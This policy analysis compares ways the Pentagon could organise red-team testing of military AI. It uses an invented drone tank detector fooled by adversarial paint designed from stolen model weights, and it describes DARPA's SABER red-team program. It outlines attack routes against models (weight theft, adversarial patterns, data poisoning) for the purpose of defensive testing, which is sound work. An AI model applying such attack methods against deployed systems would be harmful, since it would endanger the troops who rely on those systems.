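Suppose an intruder gets into a contractor's network and copies the drone's tank detector. Enemy specialists use the copy to design a paint pattern that the detector misses. Months later, tank crews paint it on their vehicles, and the infantry company's drone flies over them without reporting them.

In this invented example, the drone finds 90 per cent of tanks in ordinary paint. It finds 60 per cent of tanks with a pattern that the enemy designed without the copy, and 35 per cent with a pattern designed from it. The paint therefore lowers the detection rate by 30 percentage points even if the network is secure, and the theft lowers it by another 25. If p is the chance that the enemy has the copy, the drone should find (60 − 25p) per cent of painted tanks on average, which is 55 per cent when p is 0.2 and 40 per cent when p is 0.8. Cyber testers have the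 best evidence about p, but measuring the detection rates for the two patterns requires a trial with painted tanks.

The theft might matter less in practice. In RAND's laboratory experiment, an attacker with the exact weights did only slightly more harm than one who knew nothing specific about the model. If a test of the drone gave the same result, the program office would know that protecting the weights from theft would not be enough to stop attacks that use paint.

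The table shows what each arrangement would probably do with this attack.

| Arrangement | Copying the model | Designing the pattern | Painted tanks on a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber testers | Tested | Tested only if a specialist joins | Probably missed |
| Effectiveness testers | Assumed, not tested | Tested if a specialist joins | Tested |
| Separate AI category | Probably tested twice | Tested | Tested, perhaps twice |
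| Split by route, one risk assessment | Tested | Missed unless someone has the job | Tested |

### Leaving the attacks with cyber testers

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this arrangement in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*. Most of them work at Carnegie Mellon University, and the Department of Defense funded the research. They regard AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, because attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether that is a model or ordinary software. Cyber red teams already have rules of engagement, reporting procedures and shared tools, and they have adapted before, to the internet, cloud services and networked devices. Sinha and colleagues therefore expect that adding AI experts to these teams would be cheaper than starting again.

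They also answer the objection that AI is too different because many of its weaknesses have no patch. Security specialists already deal with a few such weaknesses, including Spectre, a family of flaws in processor design, by blocking known attacks and adding other layers of protection.

The evidence that cyber teams are ready is weaker. Sinha and colleagues drew on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teaming and 99 about AI red teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system for vulnerabilities or breaking in through its software. Sinha and colleagues see this as a reason to merge the two fields, but it also suggests that a cyber team given the joined attack today would copy the model and stop there. Published papers are a poor guide to what military teams do in secret, but the Navy's cyber handbook supports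 the same conclusion, since it never mentions AI.

Opponents argue that software and AI are fundamentally different, and that cyber procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing quickly. Sinha and colleagues reply that components which are secure separately can still be vulnerable together, so a team has to attack the whole system as an enemy would. This is a good reply for the joined attack, where the theft makes the paint more dangerous. But an enemy who takes the easiest route may skip the network and start with the paint, while a team of network specialists could spend its whole week on the ground control station and never test the paint.

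### Giving them to effectiveness testers

An operational test already has the infantry company, the drone and an opposing force with vehicles, so adding the painted tank there takes the fewest changes. It is also the best place to see whether the operator notices that something is wrong. The National Academies committee found in 2023 that researchers did not understand well how attacks on AI affect people and AI working together, and a laboratory test of the detector alone would not show this.

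The program office could give the weights to the specialist who designs the pattern, so the operational test agency would not have to steal them. The test would then cover the second and third steps of the joined attack, on the assumption that the first had succeeded.

That assumption may be too harsh. The National Academies committee thought that attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model were unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with normal protections. An evaluator who reported only the 35 per cent figure would be lowering the drone's score because of a theft that might be nearly impossible. But the committee also noted that attacks can transfer from more accessible models, so the agency could try both patterns and report both results.

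It would still have no information about p, and cyber testers who were no longer responsible for the model might treat an exposed weights file as a minor leak.

### A separate category

Proposals for a dedicated team are at least five years old. Defense One (2021) reported that Rena DeHenre, an Air Force intelligence officer, returned from a fellowship at MIT and asked which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms. A colleague told her that none existed: "You're it!" She then published an article calling for an AI red team.

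Others have since made similar recommendations. ExecutiveGov (2024) reported that MITRE wanted independent parties to red-team high-risk AI systems before the executive branch bought them. The National Academies' *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (2023) reports that a committee recommended that the Air Force set up red teaming focused on AI and test its systems against the threats the red teams found.

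The main reason for a separate team is that few people have all the necessary skills. *AI Integrity* (2026), which is about tampering with models at leading AI companies, describes a two-phase attack in which the attacker first gets into the infrastructure and then exploits the way developers build the model. Cyber red teams are good at the first phase but usually lack the machine-learning expertise for the second, while specialists in attacking models may not know how a hostile state would break in. Testing the joined attack on the drone presents the same problem, and the testers must also get the paint to work outdoors.

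A new team would not immediately have methods for testing every attack. *AI Integrity* recommends exercises led by the US government but says it is unclear how a red team should test for poisoning of a model's initial training data.

The Pentagon would also have to decide which programs belong in the category. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington research organisation CNAS, warns of "hidden AI", meaning systems that contain AI without users or testers knowing it. CNAS wants contracts to require developers to disclose which parts use AI methods that raise new testing problems. It also prefers to identify such systems by their characteristics rather than by a broad definition or vendors' reports. If the drone's manufacturer described the detector as "image processing", a separate AI team might never learn about it, but the range crew would still test the drone.

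Supporters could reply that the program office should use CNAS's approach to decide early who needs the team. This would reduce the problem, though someone would have to check the program office's decision.

### DARPA's experiment with an AI red team

The most developed attempt at a separate team is SABER, short for Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced it as a 24-month program to build an AI red team that DARPA hopes will lead to similar teams across the department. The reason, according to DARPA's *SABER* page, is that researchers have mostly tested attacks in conditions far more controlled than a battlefield.

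Program manager Nathaniel Bastian told prospective contractors in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) that the team would combine physical deception, attacks on models, cyberattack and electronic warfare. He classified attacks by both their method and what they damage. The team may use a cyber or electronic warfare method if it damages the AI, but ordinary damage to networks or radios is outside the program.

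DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) applies this rule to specific cases. Contractors may attack host software or communication links if this degrades the AI's output, but they may not attack the defending team's command posts for their own sake. The painted tank clearly fits this rule because its pattern degrades the detector's output, and the theft and the paint can both be part of one attack.

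The same rule means SABER could not replace cyber testing. An intruder who shut down the drone's ground station would also stop the company's mission, but that attack would be outside the AI team's job.

Bastian identified eight places to attack, from the scene in front of the sensors to the finished model. DARPA said it would test poisoned data pipelines and that a cyber intrusion was only one way to poison data. SABER could therefore include both the intruder in the image store and the enemy who drives marked lorries past the drone. Most schemes that divide attacks by route would assign these two to different testers.

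The plan has two series of exercises. In the first, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses rough terrain. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. Each experiment lasts at least a week. The red team gets different amounts of information about the system, from full access to the model to almost none, so the organisers can measure how much the information helps. In the drone example, this would show whether the stolen copy makes a difference of 25 percentage points or only two.

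If organisers hand over the model, though, they learn how much a stolen model would help an enemy, but not whether the enemy could steal it. DARPA also expects the team to gain access as part of an attack, for example by hacking a sensor or placing a pattern in the scene. An exercise could therefore include a real attempt to steal the model, but this isn't guaranteed.

### What SABER would measure

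Bastian proposed a single score, R, for how effective the red team is:

R = 1/(θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled so the organisers can combine them. The weights θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ add up to one and reflect how much each factor matters. A higher R means a better red team.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and an attack slows the vehicle from 10 to 4 miles an hour. P is then 0.4. If T is 0.8 and C is 0.6, R = 1/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15) ≈ 1.8. If the team then learns to prepare the same attack in half the time and at half the cost, R rises 47 per cent, to 1/(0.2 + 0.1 + 0.075) ≈ 2.7. The program's goal for the last experiment in each series is 40 per cent, so the team would exceed it without slowing the vehicle any further.

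This is reasonable for judging a red team, because an enemy is more likely to use an attack that takes little time and few resources. But it is a poor way to judge the vehicle, because an evaluator would need to know P separately, as well as how the slower speed affected the mission.

The ground vehicle also has several kinds of sensor, and DARPA told bidders to consider effects on more than one of them. A pattern that fools the camera might therefore score badly as an attack if the lidar still guides the vehicle safely. Testing the vehicle this way is more realistic than testing an image classifier alone, and closer to what effectiveness testers do.

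### How far SABER has got

The 2026 announcements are about contracts, not test results. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million award in February. In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

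The original schedule had four months of preparation followed by nine months of ground-vehicle exercises. If that schedule started with these contracts, the exercises should end in the first half of 2027. Participants need at least a Secret clearance, and DARPA must review anything they want to publish, so the public may not see detailed results even then.

SABER also excludes generative AI and does not aim to make the systems more robust, although the red team will share what it learns with the defenders. If the program succeeds, it would produce a tested team and a set of tools, but someone else would have to turn them into a permanent service that weapons programs could book.

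Bastian suggested that AI security testing might eventually have six phases of its own, matching the six phases of cyber testing in the Pentagon's 2020 guidebook and ending with separate cooperative and adversarial assessments for AI. Copying the cyber structure would make the new tests easier for program offices to understand. But both sets of phases include a search for places to attack, and for the drone both searches would probably include the computer that stores the weights.

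Testing that computer twice might be useful, because an AI specialist could notice a danger that a network specialist missed, but sending the infantry company to the range twice would be harder to justify. Testers could instead hold the AI assessment during the ordinary operational test, but then much of the separate track would merge into a combined one.

SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* lists DOT&E, Cyber Command and the NSA among SABER's partners, so both the office that judges weapons and the organisations that specialise in networks have a chance to influence the result. The partnership does not settle which of them would direct a permanent AI red team.

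### Splitting the work under one risk assessment

The last arrangement would leave intrusions with cyber testers, hostile signals with spectrum testers, and paint and decoys with the range crew. The mission-based risk assessment that the Department of Defense already requires of programs would connect their work. It must include every threat category relevant to how troops will use the system, so planners could write one scenario that crosses several categories.

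For the joined attack on the drone, the work might go like this:

1. The planning group notes that the company depends on the drone to find tanks, and writes a scenario that starts with a stolen model and ends with painted vehicles.
2. Cyber testers try to copy the weights, and record what they obtained and how long it took.
3. A machine-learning specialist designs one pattern using what they obtained and another without it.
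4. The opposing force paints both patterns on tanks, and the company flies its missions without knowing which it will meet.
5. The operational test agency reports the results for each pattern together with the cyber testers' evidence about the theft.

The current rules support a combined test more than their separate categories suggest. Under the survivability manual, operational test agencies are to use "known and newly discovered exposures or vulnerabilities" to try to disrupt critical functions during missions. If the cyber testers can read the weights, the agency could cite this passage to justify letting the specialist use them. Adversarial tests may also include coordinated attacks, and where applicable, planning must support an evaluation of how coordinated threats affect the mission.

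But the manual also allows separate test plans for different threats. If the cyber plan ends with a copied file and the range plan begins with a finished stencil, nobody is assigned to design the pattern. This arrangement is most likely to fail at that step.

A combined test is also difficult to schedule. The cyber test has to finish early enough for someone to design and paint the pattern, and engineers may retrain the detector in the meantime. The enemy would face the same delay, so including it could make the test more realistic, provided the report gives the version of the model at each step. The cyber testers might also fail to copy anything. The planners could then give the specialist the weights anyway so that the range trial could go ahead, and report that the red team did not obtain them.

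Critics could also say that when several teams share a scenario, nobody is responsible for it. A working group can plan the test but may have little power over a red team that is late or a program manager who wants to cut the painted tanks. The obvious reply is to make one organisation responsible. The operational test agency is the best existing candidate, because it already receives the live fire results and has to explain their effect on the mission. It would need help from someone who understands models well enough to check the specialist's work.

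Teams with mixed skills also have support outside the military. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that red teams for generative AI concentrate too much on flaws in individual models. They want teams from several disciplines to examine the whole system as well as the model. Generative AI is different from a tank detector, but the joined attack has the same structure, in which a weakness elsewhere makes a weakness in the model much worse.

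### Who could hold the pieces together

The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the Air Force's testing of AI as largely ad hoc. The committee wanted a senior official with the authority and money to change that. It did not propose the service's chief data and AI officer for the job, explaining that the work required special expertise in testing. The senior official could make sure that someone designs the pattern, without creating a new threat category.

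The National Academies committee also proposed separate research on an enemy who relies on camouflage and concealment and on one who tries to break in before attacking the model. This resembles a division by route. The joined attack starts with a break-in and ends with something that looks like camouflage, so it belongs with the second enemy. A program that assigned each kind of enemy to a different team would need a rule for joined attacks. The committee saw a "very close relationship" between red teams and testers as part of the answer.

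Under the Department of Defense's survivability manual, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance and best practices for testing AI, and coordinates common tools with DOT&E and the research and engineering office. The manual gives the officer no part in approving test plans or running tests. The officer could therefore help provide shared pattern-design software, but a tester would need authority from elsewhere to make a reluctant program manager use it.

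CNAS similarly recommended that the department provide testers and contractors with common, validated simulation tools, possibly including models of enemy threats. These tools would help whichever team is in charge, because someone has to design the pattern. A permanent version of SABER's red team could also supply the specialist for the third step of a combined test. The Pentagon could then have a dedicated AI red team without putting every attack on a model in a separate category.

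Looking at the whole sequence might also lead to different defences. The National Academies committee suggested considering "battle reserve" models, which presumably means keeping some models out of use until war so that the enemy cannot study them. If the intruder had copied only the drone's peacetime detector, the pattern might work less well against a reserve model. But a pattern that fools one model sometimes fools another, so the testers would have to fly the reserve model over the painted tanks too, while keeping it secret.
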